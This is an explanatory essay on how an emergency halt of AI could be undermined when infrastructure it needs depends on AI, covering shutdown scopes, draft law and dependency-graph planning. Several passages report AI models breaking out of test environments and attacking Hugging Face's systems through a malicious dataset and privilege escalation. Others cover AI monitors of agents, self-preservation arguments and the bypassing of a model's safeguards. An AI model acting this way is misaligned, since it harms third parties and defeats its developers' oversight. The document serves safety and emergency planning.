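# When the infrastructure needed to shut down AI is itself run by AI

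## The problem: a shutdown that needs what it shuts down

An emergency halt of AI is an ordered, rapid shutdown of a defined set of AI systems across one or more countries. Researchers, AI companies and members of the US Congress worked on versions of the idea in 2025 and 2026, as a last resort against systems that people can no longer control. Any such halt relies on ordinary infrastructure, such as electricity, telephone networks and fuel deliveries, and on staff who can get to work. Some of that infrastructure now uses AI, which can create a circular dependence in which switching off the AI disables a service that the halt needs.

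An invented case shows how a shutdown could come to depend on the AI it shuts down. A storm has cut grid power to a region, and on the same day the government orders a halt. The order goes out over the mobile network to data centre operators, utilities and police. The network's masts and switching sites are running on backup generators, which burn diesel. Each morning, the fuel distributor's scheduling software sends the day's orders to a large AI model in a distant data centre, which returns a plan assigning tankers to sites. The halt switches that model off, so the next morning no plan arrives and the tankers stay in the depot. When the generators run dry, some data centre operators still have not confirmed that they have complied, and officials can no longer use the mobile network to chase them or to send the order to restart.

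Each person in this chain can do their job without knowing about the rest of it. The official who drafts the order has never thought about tanker schedules, and the distributor may not know that its software calls an outside model.

### The argument in four premises

1. The halt needs a certain service, whether to send the order, to carry it out, to keep people safe while it lasts or to bring things back safely afterwards. Such a service is a shutdown-critical function.
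2. That service, as its operator runs it today, cannot work without some AI system.
3. The halt switches that AI system off.
4. No fallback takes over in time. A fallback can be people, fixed rules, older software or a weaker model.

The loop exists only if all four conditions hold, so removing any one breaks it. A government that can send its order by radio does not need the mobile network for it. A distributor that plans routes with conventional software can keep planning them during a halt. If the order exempts the scheduling model, it can keep producing delivery plans, but some AI then stays on during the halt. A dispatcher with a printed list of sites can phone the drivers and send the tankers out manually.

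That last remedy could fail too, because the dispatcher's phone may use the same mobile network. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual analysis of how AI failures might spread, argues that protective arrangements that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications or institutions. Safety therefore depends less on the number of backups than on what each one needs to work.

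Three durations make the words "in time" in the fourth premise precise. Let E be the endurance time, or how long the service keeps working after it loses the AI, F the time the fallback needs to start, and N the time for which the halt still needs the service. The loop does harm only if E < F and E < N. Suppose the network's generators hold 48 hours of diesel. If the dispatchers need 72 hours to organise deliveries by hand, the network is down for a day. If they need 36, it keeps running. And if the whole halt, including the restart, takes six hours, the diesel outlasts it however long the dispatchers take. A planner can raise E with bigger tanks, lower F by drilling the dispatchers, or lower N with a quicker halt.

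The argument also applies to each service separately. Fixing the diesel loop does not fix a similar one in water treatment or hospital supply, so planners need a method for finding these loops before an emergency.

### What kind of AI is in the loop

Whether a service depends on AI, and whether a halt would reach that AI, turns on what kind of software does the work.

An AI model is a large file of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until a program running the file can turn inputs into useful outputs, such as a question into an answer or a month of weather and sales data into a forecast. Running the trained model on new input is called inference. A halt stops inference, and usually training as well, but it does not erase the file, so the operators, or anyone else with a copy and the computers to run it, can start the model again later.

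Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, need so much computing power that they usually run in data centres, which house many servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Most customers use these models as a hosted service, in which the customer's software sends a request over a network and the provider's computers run the model and return the answer. Hosting makes a halt easier because fairly few companies control the machines. It also means that every customer loses the model at the same moment, whether they use it to distribute fuel or to write an essay.

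Other kinds of system control most physical equipment. An industrial control system is the set of sensors, small rugged computers and operator screens that runs a pumping station, a factory or an electrical substation. For example, a sensor might measure pressure, and a controller opens a valve when the reading passes a limit. Much of this automation involves no learning. The controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote, and will keep following it during a halt. Other automation does learn from data, such as a narrow machine learning model that only forecasts the next day's electricity demand, often on a computer in the utility's own building.

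A single fuel depot can use several kinds of automation. A fixed rule stops the pump when a tank is full, a small model on an office computer predicts how much diesel each site will burn, and a hosted frontier model turns those predictions into a delivery plan. A halt limited to frontier models would stop the planning, while a halt on every system that learned from data would stop the predictions too. The pump rule would keep working in both cases. People who treat "automated" and "AI" as synonyms will therefore overestimate or underestimate how much of the depot a halt would stop.

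### Sending the order, living through it, coming back

A circular dependence can spoil a halt at three points. The order may not reach everyone who must act on it, they may be unable to carry it out, or the defenders may lose their means of detecting danger. The diesel case involves the first two. The third could arise much closer to the AI companies, because they use AI to watch AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's new emergency procedure. An AI monitor reads the chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it acts) of the company's agents, which are AI systems that autonomously carry out tasks through software tools. When an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, the monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Anthropic also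 uses AI monitors. A halt that switches off the monitors does no harm if it also switches off everything they watch. But if copies of the dangerous system keep running on somebody else's servers, the defenders have switched off their own means of detecting danger while the threat remains.

A shutdown can also be technically easy and still not happen, because the country could not live through it. An official who expects hospital deliveries to fail on the third day will hesitate to give the order. One who gives it anyway may withdraw it on the third day, and the dangerous system will then be running again after the country has already suffered the disruption. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation can keep its legal authority and its physical access to a system, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the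 research organisation RAND, sees the same pressure in simpler settings. He said in an interview for Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, the competitive and operational costs of a shutdown leave companies with little incentive to use it. This form of the problem doesn't require all four premises to be true. It can arise whenever the people in charge believe that the loop exists, even if they are wrong.

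The third point is the restart. Once the dangerous system is off, the services that went down with it have to come back, some of them in a particular order. Operators may discover that they had relied on the AI for schedules, settings or know-how. Failures can also reinforce one another at this stage. In an example from Sienicki and Sienicki, broken communications slow down the repair crews, which delays the repair of the communications. Power engineers face a similar problem even without AI. After a total blackout, they have to restart the grid without any outside power, a procedure they call black start. But if only the halted AI can restore a service, the government must either do without the service or switch the AI back on.

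### From "just unplug it" to emergency planning

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reproduces an early and much-quoted statement of the dependence argument by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil had quoted in a book. Kaczynski argued that people would drift into dependence on machines without deliberately handing over power or having it seized. They would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions turned out better, until running society became too complex for human minds and "turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy, a computer scientist, thought Kaczynski's crimes murderous and insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. It describes the extreme case of the fourth premise above, in which no fallback can ever take over because nobody left alive could do the job.

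Much of the later debate about unplugging AI focused instead on the machine's motives. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014 argued that a capable system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to keep itself running, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, recounts their argument.

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers a question that officials at the UK's foreign ministry had put to its author. It lists six properties that make any system hard to switch off. The system may gain power too fast for anyone to react, or too quietly for anyone to notice. It may have no single point of failure. It may be able to defend itself, or to spread. Or other things may depend on it, as with a bank that is too big to fail, so that removing it damages things people value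 and gives those people a reason to resist. The author expected this last property, collateral damage, to cause the most immediate trouble with AI. It can make people unwilling to shut down a model even if the model never schemes or resists.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This excludes a narrow model that forecasts electricity demand, however badly it performs. The definition applies once ordinary supervision has already failed, which is when people try to shut the system down. The RAND team found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response to such an incident, and warned that containment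 may not work if the AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Other RAND researchers have even considered shutting down the internet.

Lawmakers then got a real incident. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent had been running on its models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) explains how the attack worked. The agent used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing software, which let it run code there. It then gained higher privileges and moved from system to system,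 taking tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

The breach began inside an internal OpenAI test that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. OpenAI at first treated it mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company later attributed the intrusion to models resorting to misaligned strategies, which went against what their developers wanted, to solve hard tasks. It called the intrusion the most severe activity of this kind it had identified from its models. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had also missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members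 of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The breach involved no power stations or fuel depots, and Hugging Face contained it without anything like a national halt. It bears on circular dependence indirectly, because of those five days. If the attack had still been under way on July 17, a government that wanted to stop it at the source would not have known which company's models to switch off. It could have waited or ordered several companies to switch off their models. A wider order is more likely to shut down something that a phone network or fuel distributor needs.

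### The sceptical view

There is a good case that the loop is a future risk rather than a present one. On this view, most AI in infrastructure today advises people and does not control equipment. An operator reads a forecast and decides what to do, and the breakers and valves follow fixed rules that a halt would not affect. Without the AI, the operator would have a worse forecast. Hosted frontier models are also recent arrivals. A distributor that adopted one in 2025 scheduled its tankers some other way in 2022, and the people who did the scheduling may well still work there. Vermeer adds that stopping AI worldwide would be almost impossible, but that local action, where "you literally unplug a cable", could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

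The sceptics dispute the second premise, that the service cannot run without AI, and at present it is probably the weakest of the four. But the distinction between advising and controlling matters less than it seems, because a service can depend on AI that only advises. In the diesel case, the model only gave advice, yet the tankers stayed in the depot because the distributor had no other way to produce a plan that morning. Officials can likewise be afraid to order a halt when the AI controls nothing, because losing it looks too damaging.

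Sienicki and Sienicki take dependence seriously but do not think it inevitable. Independent fallbacks, staff who keep their skills and rehearsed transitions all make a halt less disruptive. They ask whether an operator can take back a delegated task in practice, regardless of its formal right to do so. The answer may well differ between a grid control room and a fuel distributor. An operator can test this by switching the model off during a quiet period. A fuel distributor, for example, could check whether its tankers still leave the depot.

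## Deciding which AI is switched off

The tankers in the invented diesel case stay in the depot only because the halt covers the model that plans their deliveries. If the order had named a different company's model, the plan would have arrived as usual. The people who draft the order therefore decide, often without knowing it, which circular dependences exist. Yet *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" what a kill switch would shut off, who would use it and when.

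Three test cases help to compare the options. The first is an electricity utility that forecasts the next day's demand with a small machine learning model on its own computers. The second is the same utility's control room, where operators type questions to an assistant that passes them to a hosted frontier model and shows the reply. The third is a contractor that repairs power lines and assigns its crews with ordinary scheduling software. This software uses no machine learning, but it runs on rented servers in a cloud region, a group of data centres that a cloud company operates as a unit. That region may lose power during the halt.

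### Five possible scopes

A halt could cover one model, all of one developer's models, all hosted frontier models, all computing in AI data centres (those with large numbers of AI chips), or all machine learning.

| Scope of the halt | Demand forecaster | Control-room assistant | Crew scheduling software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Keeps running | Stops if it calls that model and has no substitute | Keeps running |
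| One developer's models | Keeps running | Stops unless it can switch to another developer | Keeps running |
| All hosted frontier models | Keeps running | Stops | Keeps running |
| All computing in AI data centres | Keeps running | Stops | Stops if its servers share the AI servers' power |
| All machine learning | Stops | Stops | Keeps running |

Switching off one model breaks only the products that depend on it and have no substitute. The developer can do it, together with any cloud companies that host the model for their own customers. Anthropic did something close to this in June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on June 12 to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new versions of the same underlying model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI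 models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used its export control powers. That evening Anthropic switched both versions off for everybody and left its other models on. It did so because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably check a user's nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Access returned on July 1.

The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order halted only one of several models that could find them. Halting one model makes sense when that model is itself misbehaving, but it does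 little about an ability that many models share.

The law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* advised customers not to let anything critical depend on a single tool or model, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the idea of a redundant system that can switch to another model at once. Such a system would keep the control-room assistant running if only one model were halted. If the halt covered all of one developer's models, the backup would have to come from a different developer. Subscribing to another hosted frontier model would not help if the halt covered all of them, because both models would be shut down together.

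An order to switch off all of one developer's models covers older versions and, if its drafters include them, unreleased models. An unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face breach. A single company can still carry out the order, but the government must first identify that company, which took five days in July.

Halting all hosted frontier models avoids this problem if the responsible model is among them. But several companies have to act, and a US order does not bind a developer in China. The order also does not reach copies on other people's servers. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that preventing the use of a powerful model becomes very hard once its weights (the numbers in the model file) reach malicious users or the public.

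Stopping all computing in AI data centres would also stop any of those copies running there, without anyone having to work out which model is on which machine. It would stop everything else running there too. The data centres' operators would carry out the shutdown, or someone could disconnect the buildings from outside. Barnett and colleagues consider this technically fairly simple as long as the dangerous AI is confined to data centres.

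A ban on all machine learning would shut down the demand forecaster, along with banks' fraud detection and everyone's spam filters. Nobody could carry it out in one step, because the models run on office computers, phones and factory cameras, and many owners do not know they have one. The crew scheduling software would keep running under this ban but might stop in a data centre halt. Four of the five scopes select software by who made it or how it works, while the data centre halt selects machines by where they are, so the five do not run in order from mild to severe.

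### Ordinary software in the same building

AI servers and ordinary servers often share a building, its power supply and the software that manages them. An outage at the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) on October 19 and 20, 2025 shows how far a fault in shared systems can spread, although that fault was in conventional automation and nobody had cut the power.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the disruption to DynamoDB, a database service, in the company's northern Virginia region. Other software finds DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book, and several copies of an AWS program kept its DNS entry up to date. One copy, running unusually late, replaced a new entry with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old entry because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address. The automation could not repair this, so engineers restored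 the entry by hand.

They restored the address in a little over two and a half hours. The whole outage lasted about 14 and a half, because other services had failed in the meantime and did not all recover on their own:

- Customers could not start new virtual servers.
- Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, returned errors, and so did the services that run packaged programs and spread traffic between servers.
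- People phoning companies that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or dead air.
- For almost three hours, customers could not open a support case.
- Customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, lost one way of logging in for about an hour and a half in every AWS region in the world, because it relied on Virginia.

The messaging app Signal also went down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

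Virtual servers that were already running stayed up. If the contractor's scheduling software ran on one of them and did not use DynamoDB, the crews still got their assignments. A power cut would stop those servers too, and the region would then have to restart everything. AWS had trouble with a milder version of that job. When its management program tried to reconnect to all the physical servers at once, the backlog overwhelmed it, and the engineers had no established procedure for getting it working again.

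A cloud company could keep the crew-scheduling software running by using the same kind of management program to shut down only the servers with AI chips. But that program can fail too. At AWS, it gives each physical server a temporary lease. During the outage these leases gradually ran out, and a server without one needed a new lease before its virtual servers could change state, which includes shutting down. A selective shutdown therefore relies on software that may not be working when it is needed, whereas cutting the power works regardless but also stops the crew-scheduling software.

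### Where the legal definitions put the test cases

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets its scope in layers, starting with a broad definition of AI from an earlier statute. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2022) defines AI as a machine-based system that, for objectives people have defined, can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". According to the rest of the definition, as given in a library guide from Saint Louis University, such systems perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. The demand forecaster and the assistant are plainly AI under this definition. The scheduling software makes recommendations but builds no model from what it perceives, so it probably falls outside.

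The next definition is much narrower. A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used "a quantity of computing power the cost of which would exceed $100,000,000". The Secretary of Homeland Security calculates that cost from US market prices for cloud computing. An "AI system" is AI itself, or any software, hardware or other tool that uses AI to operate autonomously. The forecaster is not covered because a utility can train one on an office computer, at a cost far below the threshold.

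The duties then fall only on a "covered entity", which has to meet three conditions:

1. It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
2. It makes that technology available to third parties through a programmatic interface (a channel through which other software sends requests), a hosted service or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year.

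Companies that operate or offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The utility meets the first condition because its assistant incorporates a frontier model, but it doesn't sell access to that model, so it has no duties under the bill. Its assistant can still stop working if the Secretary orders the model's developer to shut down. The assistant is the only one of the three test cases that the bill can affect, and only through its supplier.

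The bill fits the two smallest scopes. The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident" and could give orders only to "the covered entity at issue", so halting all hosted frontier models would take a covered incident at every company. If nobody knew the source of an attack, the Secretary would have no company to give orders to. The Hugging Face breach may not have qualified. As Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the bill counts only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that developers offer to others, while the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. A start-up with a dangerous model but few sales would not be covered either. Some of these limits could change, because the Secretary would have to update the definitions of both "covered" terms within 90 days of enactment and then every year. The bill would also have the Secretary consider backup systems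 and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

The categories in the EU's AI Act are an obvious starting point for a European drafter, although the Act regulates AI products and was not written for an emergency halt. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can operate with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other systems. Neither definition refers to a sum of money. The model behind the control-room assistant is clearly general-purpose. The Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release, so it too could fail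 to cover an unreleased model like the one in the July breach.

It is harder to decide whether the forecaster is an AI system. The European Commission issued its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) to settle such cases. According to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, they exclude systems that only execute rules written by people and systems for improving mathematical optimisation, such as linear regression. A forecaster that fits a straight line to past demand could therefore fall outside the definition, while a neural network doing the same job could fall inside it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, that the same guidelines accept optimisation as a possible objective of an AI system. A utility's night shift can't be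 expected to resolve that, so "AI system" is not a usable category for a halt, though "general-purpose AI model" is.

### Narrow or wide

The argument for a narrow scope is that the danger comes from general models that act autonomously. RAND's definition of loss of control covers only those models. A model that forecasts electricity demand cannot write code or copy itself to another server, so leaving it on adds almost no risk and helps keep the power on during a halt. Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI, expect many of the benefits of narrow AI to remain under such a regime. Officials may also be less afraid to order a shutdown that leaves the forecasting models on.

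This works well for the forecaster but badly for the assistant, because the assistant uses a general model for the narrow job of looking up switching procedures. Each time a utility replaces a small local tool with a hosted frontier model, a narrow halt would stop one more function that it would previously have spared, even though the law has not changed. If many companies do this, even a narrow halt will have wide effects.

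Agents act through other systems, which is one argument for a wide shutdown. The July agent ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and an agent's scripts and stolen passwords can still work after its model is switched off. Switching off all machine learning would not solve this problem, because a script is not machine learning. Somebody has to isolate the machines the agent touched, whatever software they run.

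The better argument is that officials may be unable to tell the dangerous system from the others in time. In June a company could not sort its own customers by nationality on the day of the order, and in July the developer behind the attack was at first unknown. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to controls over a whole data centre, such as kill switches for its chips, but judge that controls built into the chips or acting through software have no working prototypes. In an emergency, officials may therefore be able to shut down a data centre long before they can find out what is running in it. This is a good reason to halt all hosted frontier models, or certain data centres, when the source of the danger is unknown, but not to halt the forecaster, which runs in a known place on a computer too small for a frontier model.

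Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could shut down a dangerous model in the worst case they describe, where copies have spread to personal computers or a network of hijacked machines. A ban on all machine learning would lead a utility to switch off its forecasting model but would not stop the hijacked machines, because only law-abiding operators would obey it.

A sensible shutdown order would start with all hosted frontier models if nobody knows the source of the danger, and narrow to one developer once somebody does. Data centre shutdowns are worth keeping in reserve for named sites, with a list prepared in advance of the ordinary services that share them. Narrowing an order can take a while, though. In June the government took two weeks to approve the return of Mythos 5 to even a limited set of US organisations. The utility could ask beforehand for an exemption for its assistant,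 but that would keep a frontier model running, possibly the dangerous one. The utility would do better to have operators who can manage without the assistant for several weeks.

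## Mapping what depends on AI

A utility can train its operators to manage without the control-room assistant only if somebody has noticed that the control room uses one. Finding such dependences across a whole country is slow work, and planners have to do it before the emergency. It takes six steps:

1. List the shutdown-critical functions for every stage, from sending the order to the restart.
2. List what each function needs, then what each of those things needs, and so on.
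3. Mark every AI component, with the model behind it, the company that runs it and the place where it runs.
4. Record each component's fallback, how long the fallback takes to start, and the endurance time of the service that uses the component.
5. Search the result for loops.
6. Rank the loops by how soon they bind, which means the hour at which the halt first loses something it still needs.

The first two steps start by identifying what has to work, rather than everything that might break. The Open Group, an industry standards body, published a standard for this kind of modelling in 2016. According to *Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (2025), the advantage of this approach is that it focuses effort on the areas most critical to continued operation.

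The third step includes recording where each model runs, because planners don't know in advance which models a shutdown order will cover, and some orders would not cover a model on the utility's own computer. If the map is marked only "uses AI", someone will have to redo it when the order comes.

The fourth step can use three classes from *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), which describes a similar procedure for financial firms. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider in reasonable time. It is degradable if the service could go back to a manual process or fixed rules, and irreducible if there is no viable fallback. These classes suit the failure of one provider better than a halt of all of them, which can make a substitutable dependency irreducible within hours because there is no other provider to switch to.

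### What counts as a dependence

Much of the vocabulary for the second step comes from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. They wrote after the Galaxy 4 communications satellite had failed in 1998 and California had gone through a long power crisis, and they wanted a framework for how trouble in one infrastructure reaches others. Two infrastructures are interdependent, in their terms, if each depends on the other. Penn State World Campus reprints their definitions of four kinds for a course on health care systems:

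- A physical link carries goods. A railway brings coal to a power station, and the station supplies something the railway needs in return.
- A cyber link carries information, as when a power grid relies on its computerised control system.
- A geographic link is mere closeness. A power line and a fibre-optic cable slung under the same bridge have no effect on each other, but an accident on the bridge can cut both.
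- A logical link is any other kind, often a human decision. When petrol is cheap, holidaymakers fill the roads.

Shutting down AI can involve all four kinds of link. A generator's need for diesel is a physical link, and reliance on a plan from a hosted model is a cyber link. Ordinary servers that share a power supply with AI servers are linked to them geographically. An official's fear of ordering the shutdown because hospital deliveries might fail is part of a logical link.

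Hosted AI fits the cyber category less well, though. In 2001 the "commodity" passing along such a link was information, and a second cable was often an adequate backup. A hosted model may supply a judgement, such as which site should get diesel first. If the model is off, a second cable can't replace that judgement, so the planner has to find a person or a program to make it.

Planners leave out logical links more often than any other kind. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that analysts have treated these links as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely include them in assessments, partly because the field grew out of engineering and security. Anyone planning an AI shutdown should at least write down who has to make each decision and which losses would make them reverse it.

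Services can also stop together without depending on one another. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common-mode failure, in which one weakness hits several services at once, from failure that spreads from service to service. Switching off a hosted model causes common-mode failure among all its customers, which may then spread to other services. If each operator draws its own map and labels the model only as "AI supplier", nobody will see that a water company and a fuel distributor rely on the same model. In *SoK*, a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that shared AI models can create paths for failure that purely physical models of dependence do not show. Somebody therefore has to combine the maps and use the same name for the same model throughout.

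### Turning the map into a graph

A directed graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows. Here each node is a service, a machine or an AI model, and an arrow from one node to another means the first depends on the second. A loop is a path of arrows that returns to its starting node.

Nobody will find the loops by eye on a map with thousands of nodes, but a computer can find them by looking for strongly connected components. Each component is a group of nodes, as large as possible, in which the arrows lead from any node to any other. Every loop lies inside one of these groups, and a group of one node contains a loop only if that node has an arrow to itself. Robert Tarjan published an algorithm in 1972 that finds all the groups in a single pass through the map. The groups also help with the restart. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a proposal for repairing large software systems,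 the services in each group restart together, and the groups are ordered so that a service comes back before services in other groups that call it.

Arrows on a dependency map don't show whether a system needs all of its inputs or just one of them. A tanker round needs both a driver and a route plan, but a phone mast can run on either mains power or a generator. If planners assume that every input is required, each backup they add looks like one more thing that can fail. If they assume that any one input is enough, a tanker with a driver but no route plan looks ready to leave. *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017) points out this weakness in one earlier model, which could represent a substation that survives with any one router but not a substation that needs two.

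Banerjee, Basu and Sen (2017), in *On Hardening Problems in Critical Infrastructure Systems*, write each dependence as a logical formula. In their notation, a ← bc + d means that a works if b and c both work, or if d does. One of their examples is a loop between a control centre and a generator. The generator needs signals from the centre, and the centre needs electricity from either the generator or a battery. They admit that the main difficulty is getting the formulas right, which takes careful study of the infrastructure or experts who know it.

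To see what a failure does, a planner removes a node. Anything that needs that node also fails, unless it has an alternative that still works. The planner repeats this rule until nothing more fails. *Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems* (Barrère, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rule for factories and waterworks. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues with three power components and four communications components, losing two power components brings down the other five in three steps.

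A halt planner has to add the endurance times, because the number of steps doesn't give the number of hours. Let T(x) be the hour at which x stops, and E(x) the number of hours x lasts after losing what it needs.

- If x needs only y, then T(x) = T(y) + E(x).
- If x needs both y and z, then T(x) = min(T(y), T(z)) + E(x), because the first loss starts the clock.
- If x needs either y or z, then T(x) = max(T(y), T(z)) + E(x), because only the second loss does.

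The last formula assumes the alternative is ready when the first source fails. An alternative that starts late leaves a gap in supply, which does no harm if stocks further along the chain last until it starts.

### A loop with seven nodes

The diesel case and all its endurance times are invented, and the case fits on a small graph. In it, a storm has already cut mains power.

| Node | What it depends on | Hours it lasts without that (invented) |
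|---|---|---|
| Halt | Command centre, to chase data centre operators and order the restart | 0 |
| Command centre | Mobile network | 0 |
| Mobile network | Generators | 2, on batteries |
| Generators | Diesel delivery | 36, on fuel in the tanks |
| Diesel delivery | Routing software | 4, while tankers finish their rounds |
| Routing software | Hosted model | 12, on the current plan |
| Hosted model | No halt being in force | 0 |

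The arrows lead from the halt down the table to the hosted model and then back to the halt, so all seven nodes form one strongly connected component. The last arrow means that the halt switches the model off, while the others mean that one node needs the next. The control centre and the generator also form a loop, but they keep each other running and fail only after an outside fault. The loop through the halt starts to fail when someone carries out the halt order.

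The model stops at hour 0. The routing software's last plan runs out at hour 12, and the tankers finish their rounds at hour 16. The generators run dry 36 hours later, at hour 52, and the masts' batteries last until hour 54. The loop binds then, because the command centre loses contact with the data centres. If the halt and restart take 72 hours, officials are cut off for the last 18. If they take 48, officials finish with six hours to spare, and planners can deal with more urgent loops first.

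This calculation assumes that the tanks are full when deliveries stop. If they are half full, the loop binds at hour 36. It is safer to use the stock held on an ordinary bad day than the tanks' rated capacity, and to use the worst site's stock where one site matters more than the rest.

Now suppose the depot keeps a printed list of sites, and a dispatcher assigns rounds to the drivers in person. Diesel delivery then needs either the routing software or the printed list. Calling in staff and setting priorities takes 24 hours, so deliveries stop at hour 16 and resume at hour 24, before the tanks would have run dry at hour 52. The mobile network stays up, and the circular dependency no longer causes it to fail.

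A second search for strongly connected components would still return the same seven nodes, because the arrow from diesel delivery to the routing software is still there. Only the "either" on that link shows that the tankers can run without the software. The fifth step therefore needs two tests. The planner first runs the search to find candidate loops, then switches off the AI on the map and traces the failures to see which of those loops can't work without it.

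It would be worse for the fallback dispatcher to phone the drivers than to meet them at the depot, because phoning makes deliveries depend on the mobile network, which depends on the generators, which depend on the deliveries. This smaller loop contains no AI and will keep running if the dispatcher starts by hour 54. If the dispatcher starts at hour 60, the phones no longer work and the tankers can't be called out. A dispatcher at the depot with the printed list can still send them out at hour 60 and bring the network back.

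### What the existing inventories cover

US planners can start with the National Critical Functions, a list of 55 functions published in 2019 by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It includes transmitting electricity, providing wireless networks and storing fuel. CISA chose functions whose loss would badly damage the country, a broader criterion than being needed to shut down AI. The list also doesn't show which functions use AI.

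The federal government's AI use-case inventories help with the third step, but only for its own agencies. An executive order of December 2020 required the inventories, and White House guidance of April 2025 still requires annual updates. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to take part. A planner can use the inventories to check whether a civilian agency with a role in the halt uses AI for that role. The inventories don't cover utilities, phone companies or fuel distributors, and they don't include endurance times.

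Electricity has a survey of its own. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* describes an analysis of five kinds of grid software, from real-time control to outage management. The laboratory puts each product into one of four classes:

- Traditional products show no evidence of AI.
- Emerging products have AI planned or in development.
- Hybrid products connect to outside applications for it.
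- Native products have it built in.

Staff used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to collect vendors' public claims, and the laboratory's experts reviewed the results. Nobody tested the products, and the laboratory warns that marketing may overstate what they do. For planning a halt, the "hybrid" label is useful because it indicates an outside connection. The "native" label doesn't rule one out, since a built-in feature may still send its requests to a hosted model. The survey also doesn't show which utilities have switched a feature on, because it covers only products.

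According to Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, New York's regulators began reviewing AI use by gas, water and electric utilities on September 17, 2026. They ordered the utilities to provide "a complete inventory" of AI uses because the actual extent of AI in the state's utilities "remains unclear", as quoted in Utility Dive. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), the companies must report twice a year and state whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI. The first filings were due after 60 days, in mid-November.

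This is the most promising of the US efforts because it is compulsory and its broad definition of AI covers even a small demand forecaster. But the regulators plan to judge the utilities' procedures against accepted frameworks for AI governance. Shelby argues that such frameworks test whether an AI system is trustworthy, and that a firm can pass while being unable to operate without the system. The state could close much of this gap by adding columns for where each model runs, what would replace it, and how long the utility could operate before the replacement is running.

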